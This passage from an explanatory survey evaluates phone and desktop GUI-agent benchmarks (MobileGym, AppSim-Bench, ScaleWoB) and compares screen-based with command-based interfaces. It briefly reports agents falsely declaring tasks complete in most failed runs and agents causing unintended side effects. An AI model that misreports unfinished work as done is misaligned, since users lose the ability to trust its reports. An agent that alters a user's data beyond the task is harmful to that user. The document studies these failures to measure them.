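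How often an agent causes side effects doesn't depend only on its success rate. UI-Venus and GUI-Owl completed almost the same share of tasks, but GUI-Owl caused side effects nearly twice as often. That difference would matter to someone choosing between them for a phone with real contacts and bank accounts.

Gemini wrongly declared the task complete in about five out of six failed runs. On a real phone, the owner might not notice until much later. Ying and colleagues reduced such false claims in Coati by about a third by checking them against the phone's records, such as the last screen of each app the agent had used.

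Tasks that require moving information from one app to another, such as sending the title of a RedNote post to a friend on WeChat, were particularly hard. Gemini completed only 33% of them, compared with 82% of tasks that need a single action.

Wu and colleagues also sort the tasks into four difficulty levels, and every agent's success rate falls from each level to the next. They assigned the levels using the results of eight of these nine agents, so the decline is less informative for those eight. The ninth, Qwen3-VL-4B, was not used to assign the levels, and its success rate also falls, from 71% on the easiest level to 12% on the second and below 1% on the two hardest.

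Because nothing in the simulator is real, researchers can also test actions that would be dangerous on an actual phone. On 14 tasks such as large transfers and account deletions, Gemini succeeded 68% of the time. Wu and colleagues found no sign that any agent explicitly refused, but they designed these tasks to test ability, not whether an agent should refuse.

### From the simulator to a real phone

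Wu and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-4B in MobileGym on 160 separate tasks. Its success rate on the 256 test tasks rose from 9.4% to 22.2%. They then checked whether the improvement carried over to a physical Redmi phone with the real apps.

They chose the tasks for this check by running the original and the trained model four times each in the simulator:

- On 26 tasks, the original model passed at most once and the trained model at least three times.
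- On 21 tasks, both passed at least three times.
- On 189 tasks, both passed at most once.
- The remaining 20 tasks fell somewhere in between.

They left out the 189 tasks that both models nearly always failed, apart from a random sample of 15. Of the other 67, they dropped eight that they couldn't safely or equivalently reproduce on the phone, which left 59.

| | Original model | Trained model | Gain |
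|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator | 33.9% | 76.7% | 42.8 points |
| Real phone | 32.2% | 72.9% | 40.7 points |

The share of the gain that carried over is:

40.7 ÷ 42.8 = 95.1%

This is good evidence that skills learned in the simulator can work on a real phone. The contacts, places and other details differed between the two, so the model can't have been repeating memorised taps. Successful runs were also similar in length. On tasks that change something on the phone, the trained model took about 10 steps in the simulator and 12 on the real phone.

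But the 95.1% applies only to these 59 tasks. Wu and colleagues chose most of them because the model already did well on them in the simulator or had improved there, which is why the gain is 42.8 points here and only 12.8 on the full test set. The sample also included 15 tasks that both models nearly always failed in the simulator, and both failed them every time on the phone. This suggests that the models would rarely succeed on the phone at tasks they fail in the simulator, but 15 tasks are too few to be sure.

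The selection also removed some of the hardest cases for a simulator. The eight dropped tasks involved irreversible changes or account data that the researchers couldn't recreate, and a real app might behave differently from the simulated version in these situations.

The percentage is also less precise than it appears. The two gains differ by little more than one task out of 59, and each model had only one attempt per task on the phone. The study covers one model and one phone, and Wu and colleagues present it as proof that such transfer is possible rather than as a comprehensive study.

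Since researchers can't read the data inside most real apps, Wu and colleagues had Qwen3.6-Plus judge the 118 runs from screenshots and then reviewed every run by hand. The model misjudged 12 runs (10.2%), accepting eight failures and rejecting four successes. GPT-5.4 also made 12 mistakes, some of them on different runs. The results above use the corrected judgments, but a benchmark that relied on such a judge without checking could easily rank two similar agents in the wrong order.

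### AppSim-Bench: can people spot the imitation?

AppSim-Bench has 557 tasks in 17 simulated apps, nine of them Chinese and eight English. Human developers specified the screens and data, coding agents wrote the apps, and the developers then tested and corrected them. The Uber Eats imitation took 23 rounds of corrections across ten pages.

Feng and colleagues tested 19 agents. Claude Opus 4.7 did best, completing 50.3% of the tasks. All 19 agents failed on the same 28.6% of the tasks. On tasks that take a person at least 11 steps, Gemini 3 Pro did best, completing 33.3%.

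Many of these failures had little to do with misreading the screen. Feng and colleagues checked 1,287 steps from three agents' failed attempts at shopping tasks involving numbers, and found that an agent misread a value in only one. In another task, the agent had to add up the three most expensive items in a long shopping cart. Every total the agents gave was too low, which suggests they stopped scrolling before the end of the list.

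To check how realistic the apps look, seven people compared real and simulated versions without knowing which was which. They could also answer "undecided".

| | Single screenshots | Sequences of screenshots |
|---|---|---|
| Judgments | 510 | 255 |
| Undecided | 46.3% | 35.7% |
| Chose the real app, when they made a choice | 81.0% | 84.8% |

Feng and colleagues conclude that the apps are visually realistic. The undecided answers partly support this, but participants picked the real app much more often than the 50% or so expected from guessing, so the imitations are close but recognisable. That may not matter much for testing agents, since an agent only needs the buttons to look and behave enough like real ones.

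Feng and colleagues also checked how often missing pages might have helped an agent. If an agent opens a part of an app that isn't needed for any task, it sees a notice that the page is under development. This could help the agent, because the notice shows more plainly than a real app would that it has gone the wrong way. Of 654 runs by three agents in six apps, 4.3% succeeded after the agent had seen such a notice.

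They treat 4.3% as the most that the notices could have added to the success rate, since some of these agents would have recovered anyway. The figure was higher for GPT-5, which saw a notice and succeeded in 7.3% of its runs, a substantial share for an agent that completed only 33% of the full benchmark. The check also doesn't cover runs that may have failed only because the agent took a route that works in the real app but is missing from the imitation.

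### ScaleWoB: apps generated by coding agents

ScaleWoB, which Liu and colleagues first called SimuWoB, leaves more of the work to coding agents. The released benchmark has 120 tasks in 63 generated apps, based on what 86 people said they would like a phone agent to do.

A coding agent starts from an app's name, visual style and main features, and sometimes screenshots. It writes a design document, builds the app as a web page, then reviews and revises it over several rounds. It adds the tasks, and a short verifier program for each, only after these revisions. This order makes it less likely that only one route through the app works.

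Another agent then attempts every task. If it fails, a human expert decides whether the agent made a mistake or the app is broken, and broken apps go back for repair. Liu and colleagues also checked all the released apps and tasks by hand. People completed 92.1% of the tasks, which suggests that nearly all of them are possible.

The five agents averaged 27.9% overall and 17.8% on the long tasks. Liu and colleagues didn't report results for two small models on the 46 tasks that need an answer in a required format, because those models couldn't reliably produce one. The overall average counts these tasks as failures for both models. On the other 74 tasks, the five agents averaged 36.4%. The three agents that attempted everything averaged 36.9% overall and 25.2% on the long tasks.

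Liu and colleagues also ran the same five agents on 20 tasks in 17 real apps and judged the results by hand. The agents ranked in the same order as in ScaleWoB. This supports using the generated apps to compare agents whose scores differ widely, as these did (from 9% to 43% overall). It doesn't show that the benchmark could correctly rank two similar agents, or that an agent's ScaleWoB score is close to its success rate on a real phone.

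### What simulated apps leave out

Simulated apps usually skip the parts of phone use that have nothing to do with the task. *Xiaomi-GUI-0 Technical Report* (2026), by the SeerRay Team, lists many, including expired logins, tests that the user is human, payment checks and permission requests. Real pages can also load slowly, and apps change with updates.

Leaving these out should usually make a test easier. In MobileGym, the agent waits 0.8 seconds after each action and then gets a screenshot. On a real phone with a slow connection, the page might still be loading at that point, and an agent that taps "order" again could order twice. A simulated app also keeps the same layout until its developers change it, so an agent trained there may learn where buttons are in one version and struggle with the next.

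Pop-ups test whether an agent can recover from unexpected events, a skill that ordinary benchmarks measure poorly. Lim and colleagues studied a related problem by restoring AndroidWorld runs to the point just after an agent's first mistake. In 80 human-checked cases, the agent that did better from a clean start was worse at recovering. FinalRun with Gemini 3.0 Flash succeeded 66% of the time from a clean start and 44% from the mistake, while Gemini 3.8 Flash without FinalRun succeeded 51% and 54% of the time. *Are Android GUI Agents Robust Against Runtime Anomalies?* (2026) introduces a benchmark for unexpected events.

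MobileGym can store a pop-up as data, so researchers could run the same task with and without it and measure exactly how much harder the pop-up makes the task. This comparison is difficult on a real phone. Wu and colleagues leave it for future work.

Some teams cite the gap between AndroidWorld and real-phone scores as evidence that simulated tests are misleading. *HyMobileAgent* (2026) reports 82.6% on AndroidWorld and 42.0% on its own tasks on physical phones. The SeerRay Team tested agents on RealMobile, its set of 100 tasks in 14 commercial apps on real phones. The table combines those results with AndroidWorld and MobileGym scores, in percent.

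| Agent | AndroidWorld | MobileGym | RealMobile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed 2.0 Pro | 71.5 | 52.0 | 80.0 |
| UI-Venus-1.5-8B | 73.7 | 15.4 | 16.0 |
| GUI-Owl-1.5-8B (reasoning version) | 71.6 | 15.1 | 26.0 |

The three agents score almost the same on AndroidWorld, but Seed scores far higher on the other two benchmarks. For these agents, scores on MobileGym's imitations of everyday apps predict much better which will do well on real phones than scores on AndroidWorld's simpler apps do.

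Seed did better on RealMobile than in either of the other tests, so the scores don't show that real phones are always harder. The tasks are also different, and 57% of RealMobile's involve more than one app, so the smaller models may have failed because of the planning rather than pop-ups or logins. RealMobile also removes some obstacles by using test accounts that are already logged in and stopping tasks with a payment at the final confirmation page.

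Measuring the bias from missing obstacles requires running the same tasks on both the simulator and the phone. Wu and colleagues' comparison on 59 tasks comes closest to this. Success rates were higher on the simulator than on the phone, by 1.7 points for the original model and 3.8 points for the trained one. The difference could be larger for the tasks they had to leave out.

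## The same tasks through screens and through direct commands

Comparing AppWorld and AndroidWorld scores can't show how much the interface matters, because the tasks, apps and verifiers differ too. Several research groups have therefore given agents the same tasks through both kinds of interface. Scores differed by about 1 to 35 points, with screens ahead in some studies and commands in others. Most of this variation seems to come from which commands the agents had and which tasks the researchers chose.

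"Direct commands" here means API calls and instructions that an agent types into a command line, or shell. A shell usually gives wider access than a flat API, since an agent can also use it to search files or run small programs.

### What a matched comparison keeps the same

In a matched comparison, researchers run the same model on the same tasks, with the same starting state, verifier and time limit, and change only the interface. They can then attribute the difference in scores to it:

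effect of the interface = success rate through screens − success rate through commands

For Jane's message, both agents would get the request in the same words, start with the same conversations and be graded by the same check of the messaging database. A verifier that inspects the screen would be unfair to an agent using commands, which may never open the app. *Beyond the GUI Paradigm* leaves out the AndroidLab benchmark for this reason.

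The harness is harder to match, since one agent needs a program that takes screenshots and the other needs one that runs commands. The two agents may also differ in what they can do at all. Some tasks are impossible with the commands available, so a score through commands has two parts:

success rate through commands = coverage × success rate on covered tasks

Coverage is the share of tasks for which a working sequence of commands exists. If 80% of the tasks can be done through commands and the agent completes 90% of those, it scores 72% overall.

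### Phone tasks without the phone screen

*Beyond the GUI Paradigm*, from June 2026, compares the two approaches in the setting closest to the simulated phones described so far. The researchers ran coding agents, which normally write software, on AndroidWorld and on 117 MobileWorld tasks. These agents worked through the Android Debug Bridge, a developer tool for running commands on a connected phone, and got back only text, not screenshots. The researchers also ran three GUI agents on the same tasks with the same verifiers.

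| Agent | Interface | AndroidWorld (%) | MobileWorld (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.7 | Commands | 71.8 | 51.9 |
| mini-swe-agent with Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Commands | 70.7 | 43.6 |
| Terminus-2 with GPT-5.3 Codex | Commands | 63.2 | 36.2 |
| Terminus-2 with MiniMax M2.7 | Commands | 55.2 | 16.8 |
| GUI-Owl-1.5-32B | Screens | 69.3 | 43.2 |
| MAI-UI-8B | Screens | 68.1 | 26.3 |
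| Qwen3-VL-32B | Screens | 57.8 | 13.3 |

The best agent using commands beat the best GUI agent by 2.5 points on AndroidWorld, or about three tasks out of 116. The researchers call the interface the only variable, but no model was tested with both interfaces. Claude Opus 4.7 was a leading proprietary model, while GUI-Owl is a much smaller model trained to operate screens. The results show that agents can do well on phone tasks without seeing the screen, but not how much of the score is due to the interface.

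Other differences within the study are larger than those 2.5 points. Sonnet 4.6 used the same commands in three harnesses and scored between 59.8% and 70.7% on AndroidWorld. The researchers also gave agents four ready-made tools for reading and changing files and databases, tasks that otherwise required raw shell commands. These tools raised GPT-5.3 Codex's score by 14 points in one harness, partly because the model often got the quotation marks in its commands wrong. They made no difference to Opus's score.

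The researchers also measured coverage. They looked for a command solution to every task, with up to five attempts each, and found one for 103 of AndroidWorld's 116 tasks. The other 13 involve things like copying out a receipt from a photo, drawing freehand or recording audio. Claude's score splits up like this:

88.8% coverage × 80.9% success on covered tasks = 71.8%

GUI-Owl completed 71.6% of the same 103 tasks, 9 percentage points less than Claude. But it completed about half of the other 13, while Claude completed none of them. If commands had covered four fewer tasks and the success rates had stayed the same, GUI-Owl would have scored higher than Claude on the whole benchmark.

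Unlike AppFunctions or PARE's API, these commands let an agent change an app's files and database directly, without going through the app's own functions. An assistant on an ordinary phone wouldn't normally have such access, so the scores are weak evidence of how well it would do with the functions app developers choose to offer.

### When the commands are missing

*GUI vs. CLI* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) came closer to a matched comparison, but on desktop computers. It used 440 tasks in 18 programs, including an audio editor, a spreadsheet and a web browser. The prompts told the GUI agents to only click, drag, scroll and type. They told the CLI agents to use CLI-Anything, a collection of ready-made commands for desktop programs, and not to edit the resulting files directly. Nothing else enforced these limits, so they depended on the models following instructions.

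Three models worked through both interfaces. The figures are the percentage of tasks that passed every check.

| Model | Screens | Commands |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 59.1 | 24.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.9 | 24.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 49.1 | 25.2 |
| GPT-5.5 | Not tested | 48.2 |

The paper mainly compares the best score through screens, 59.1% by GPT-5.4, with the best score through direct commands, 48.2% by GPT-5.5. This understates the gap, because the newer model used the commands. The same model scores 24 to 35 points higher through screens than through commands.

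The three models' scores differed by 10 points on screens but by less than one point with commands, which suggests that the available commands limited their scores. Higher scores were still possible with those commands, since GPT-5.5 scored twice as high.

Zhou and colleagues examined 80 failed runs by GPT-5.5 and attributed 94% of them mainly to commands that were missing or didn't work as documented. They also compared the commands with the conditions that the verifiers check, several for each task, and found that the original commands could satisfy only 37.6% of them. Oddly, GPT-5.5 still passed 48.2% of the tasks. Perhaps the tasks it passed had few conditions, or it found commands built into the programs themselves, which the rules allowed.

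After the researchers repaired the missing commands, success rose from 48.2% to 69.3%. They had used the verifiers to decide what to repair, so they rightly treat 69.3% as an upper bound. The increase also isn't evidence that commands work better than screens, because nobody made similar repairs to the programs' menus and buttons.

Some problems are subtle. For example, a program may automatically name a new object when a person creates it through a menu. An agent that creates the object by command may have to supply the name itself, and if it guesses wrong, the verifier rejects an otherwise correct object.

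*MCPWorld* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) had already found a similar problem. It tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 201 tasks in ten desktop programs that offered functions through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to give language models tools. Claude completed 70.6% of the tasks through the screen, 53.2% with the functions alone and 75.1% with both.

Missing functions caused 48% of the failures in the functions-only version. If Claude had succeeded in all of those cases, its score would have been about 76%, higher than its score using the screen, but some of those tasks would probably have failed for another reason.

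The quality of the commands matters as well as their number. Wu, Tao and Guo (2026), in *A Decade in a Day*, gave an agent the same desktop tasks with different sets of commands:

| Commands available | Success rate (%) |
|---|---|
| CLI-Anything | 17.4 |
| The programs' own interfaces for developers | 68.5 |
| New commands, generated and tested automatically | 72.3 |
| The same, plus commands for common goals | 74.5 |

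The best and worst sets differ by 57 points, more than any gap between screens and commands in the other studies. GPT-5.4 and the Claude models used the worst set in *GUI vs. CLI*, so their low scores there are probably due more to CLI-Anything than to commands in general.

### When every button has a matching command

Coverage stops being a problem if researchers build the software themselves and offer the same operations through screens and direct commands. Aggarwal and Welleck of Carnegie Mellon University did this in *Computer-Use Agents Are Embodied Generalists* (November 2026). Their agents had to navigate 3D buildings, pick out parts of objects in 3D scans and mark moving objects in videos, rather than use phone apps.

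The comparisons used Google's Gemini Flash models. Within each comparison, the model, inputs and operations were the same for screens and direct commands. To move forward in a building, for example, an agent could press a button on the screen or call a function. All scores are out of 100, but the measures differ by task.

| Task | Screen | API | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a described place | 85.2 | 83.9 | +1.3 |
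| Finding a place with a guide's help | 63.4 | 67.4 | −4.0 |
| Marking part of an object in a 3D scan | 28.1 | 26.7 | +1.4 |
| Marking moving objects in a video | 94.6 | 95.8 | −1.2 |

The screen was slightly better in two cases and the API in the other two. The paper gives no margins of error for these scores, so even the 4-point difference may be due to chance. The results are good evidence that a capable model can use either interface about equally well if both offer the same operations.

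The result is less certain to hold on a phone. The agents worked with a few purpose-built controls, whereas a shopping app can have dozens of small buttons and several layers of menus. The tasks are also visual, so an agent that calls functions still has to interpret images. On a phone, an agent using an API can often avoid images entirely, so the API may be a bigger advantage there.

### Has the gap narrowed?

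Aggarwal and Welleck also state that the gap between screens and APIs has been narrowing as models improve. One of the two sources they cite is their own earlier benchmark, *Programming with Pixels* (Aggarwal and Welleck, 2026). It used 300 software engineering tasks in the code editor VS Code and tested three generations of Claude Sonnet, released between October 2024 and May 2025.

| Model | Screen only (%) | Screen plus file and shell commands (%) | Gap (points) |
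|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 10.5 | 45.5 | 35.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 17.7 | 49.4 | 31.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.0 | 22.3 | 50.7 | 28.4 |

The gap narrowed by about 7 points in seven months but was still large. The agents with commands also kept the screen, so the figures measure the benefit of adding commands to a screen, not how well commands work alone. All agents had a limit of 20 steps, which could have been harder on those that had to edit code by clicking and typing, but raising the limit to 250 on some tasks didn't change the overall pattern.

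The size of the gap also depends on the kind of work. The success rate for completing short functions was 25% through the screen and 100% with commands. In a category that included changing the editor's settings, commands made almost no difference for any of the three models. A benchmark with more settings tasks and fewer coding tasks would have had a much smaller gap.

The other source is ApprenticeBench, from the company NeoCognition. Aggarwal and Welleck cite it as finding that the strongest agents do at least as well through screens as through APIs, but they give no scores from it. Their own 2026 comparison reports one score per interface for each task, so it can't show a trend either. The evidence that the gap is narrowing therefore comes mainly from three Claude models on programming tasks, all from before mid-2025. Newer models have probably narrowed it further, because they operate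 screens much better, but these sources don't measure by how much.

Results from different studies can't be combined to show a trend. In *Programming with Pixels*, Claude 3.7 Sonnet did 32 points worse when it had only the screen, but in *MCPWorld* it did 17 points better through the screen than through functions. One reason the results differ is that *MCPWorld* also let its "GUI-only" agent run shell commands, which *Programming with Pixels* adds only in its stronger version.

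In all five comparisons, both sides had the same tasks and verifiers, but the comparisons differed in what else they kept the same. Positive numbers mean that screens did better.

| Comparison | Same model? | Same operations? | Screens minus commands (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Beyond the GUI Paradigm*, AndroidWorld | No | No | −2.5 |
| Zhou and colleagues, desktop | Yes | No | +24 to +35 |
| Yan and colleagues, desktop | Yes | No, and the GUI agent had a shell | +17 |
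| Aggarwal and Welleck, programming | Yes | No, and the agent with commands kept the screen | −28 to −35 |
| Aggarwal and Welleck, 3D scenes and video | Yes | Yes | −4 to +1 |

### How the choice of tasks favours an interface

AndroidWorld was designed for GUI agents, so its tasks had to be possible by tapping but not necessarily by direct command, and 13 of them have no command solution. In MobileWorld, the same is true of 16 of the 117 tasks in the comparison. A few of these need information that appears only in one panel of an app, such as the total of a shopping cart.

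*Beyond the GUI Paradigm* also introduces 45 tasks that favour commands. The agents using commands completed 60.7% to 68.9% of them, and the GUI agents completed 22.2% to 33.3%. The table averages the three agents in each group.

| Kind of task | Example | GUI agents (%) | Agents using commands (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changing many items | Delete every .apk file in Downloads | 46 | 76 |
| Filtering | List expenses above my average spending | 32 | 73 |
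| Totals and rankings | Find this month's top three expense categories | 30 | 82 |
| Combining apps | Did anyone text me during yesterday's meetings? | 7 | 38 |
| Hidden information | Which apps have permission to use my location? | 17 | 48 |

The gap is largest for tasks that involve totals and rankings. An agent with a shell can add up a thousand expenses with one database query, while a GUI agent has to scroll through them and remember the amounts. Changing many items by tapping is slow but still works.

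These tasks are plausible, and three people rated each one for realism. But the researchers made sure that every task could be solved with commands and did not apply a similar test to the screen route. The results show how much commands can help with tasks that suit them, but not how often such tasks come up in daily life or how the same model would do with each interface. The label "hidden" also slightly overstates the advantage of commands, since recent versions of Android list the apps with location permission in the settings.

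Zhou and colleagues tried not to favour either interface. They took their tasks from a GUI benchmark, where many of the original instructions described the steps to take on the screen. An instruction such as "Open Jane's contact, tap Edit and change the number" would give a GUI agent most of the steps, so they rewrote such instructions to describe only the outcome, as in "Change Jane's number to 555-0199". They also removed tasks that depended on one interface and added others to balance the set.

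Balancing the whole set of tasks makes the comparison fairer, but parts of the set can still favor one side. GPT-5.5 with commands passed all the tasks in a game development program, while the best GUI agents passed 84%. On web tasks, GPT-5.5 with commands passed 35%, while the best GUI agent passed 88%. Adding more game development tasks would therefore shift the average in favor of commands, and adding more web tasks would shift it in favor of the GUI, even if the agents stayed the same.

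Agents did slightly better with commands than with screens even on visual design, because many of those tasks involve diagrams. An agent can place a shape or connect two boxes more precisely by command than by dragging them with a mouse.

Tasks that only one interface can do may be the main reason to choose that interface, so removing them from the comparison is a problem. A clearer solution is to keep them and report separate scores for tasks possible both ways, tasks that need the screen and tasks that need commands. The first group would show how the interface affects an agent's reliability, and the other two would show what each interface makes possible.

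Many phone tasks probably require using the screen. The Decoder reports that Microsoft considers mobile apps a good use for GUI agents because these apps often restrict outside access to their APIs.

The screen can also provide information that a command doesn't return. *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, mentions coloured warnings, disabled buttons and page layout as clues that help agents recover from mistakes. An API could return the same information as text, such as a message that a post needs a tag. The developer decides whether it does, and that choice also affects the agent's score.

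### Why step counts aren't comparable

*Beyond the GUI Paradigm* reports that agents using commands needed 10.7 steps on average for the 45 tasks, while GUI agents needed 18.6. These counts can't be compared directly as amounts of work, because a step isn't the same amount of work for both kinds of agent.

In one example, the task is to delete a video from the Movies folder. The GUI agent takes seven steps to open the Files app, find the folder, search for the video, delete it and check that it is gone. The agent using direct commands takes three steps to list the files, delete the video and list the files again. The GUI agent spends most of its steps on navigation.

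An agent can also put several commands into one step, and the prompts in this study encouraged that. A single line could delete a hundred files. The step count therefore depends partly on how many commands the model tends to combine, and writing one long line correctly isn't necessarily less work for the model than writing several short ones.

The saving in steps also depends on the tasks. On AndroidWorld, Claude Opus took 15.2 steps and GUI-Owl took 15.5. Even on the 45 tasks, the GUI agent Qwen3-VL took 12.9 steps, fewer than the 15.4 taken by an agent using commands with MiniMax M2.7. But Qwen3-VL also had the lowest success rate, and it may have taken fewer steps because it gave up early.

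Step counts aren't even comparable between two sets of commands. In *A Decade in a Day*, Wu and colleagues asked an agent to colour a map by each country's gross domestic product, using categories of equal width. In an old version of the mapping program QGIS, the agent had to build eleven categories one by one, and it failed after 33 turns. A newer version has a function that creates them all from a single number, and the same agent succeeded in 11 turns, reading 36,000 tokens instead of 662,000.

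For the same reason, a 50-step limit doesn't give the two interfaces equal chances. A time or cost limit is better, although it also favors the interface with faster software. Zhou and colleagues report that GPT-5.4 took an average of 456 seconds per task through screens and 254 through commands. However, it failed three quarters of the tasks with commands, and some of those runs may have been short because the agent found no suitable command and stopped. The fairest comparison would be of time or cost on only the tasks that the agent completed both ways.

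### What a matched phone test would need

None of these comparisons tests the same model with both screens and direct commands on a simulated phone. *Beyond the GUI Paradigm* uses phone tasks but different models for the two methods, and the studies that use the same model for both test desktop programs or 3D scenes and videos.

MobileGym would suit such a test because it resets exactly and compares the phone's data before and after a task. Researchers would have to add a function for every change an agent can make through the screens, so that both interfaces cover the same changes. One model that can read images would then attempt every task through both interfaces, with the same time limit.

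A third version of the task could separate the difficulty of navigating an app from the difficulty of recognising and tapping the right buttons. The agent would move from screen to screen by choosing named actions from a text list, as PARE's simulated user does. Suppose, for illustration, that an agent succeeds in changing Jane's number 90% of the time with functions, 85% with named actions and 70% with screenshots. Navigation would then lower the success rate by 5 points, and recognising and tapping the right buttons would lower it by another 15. Developers would know that a better map of the app could help the agent only a little, and that most of the improvement would have to come from better visual grounding.
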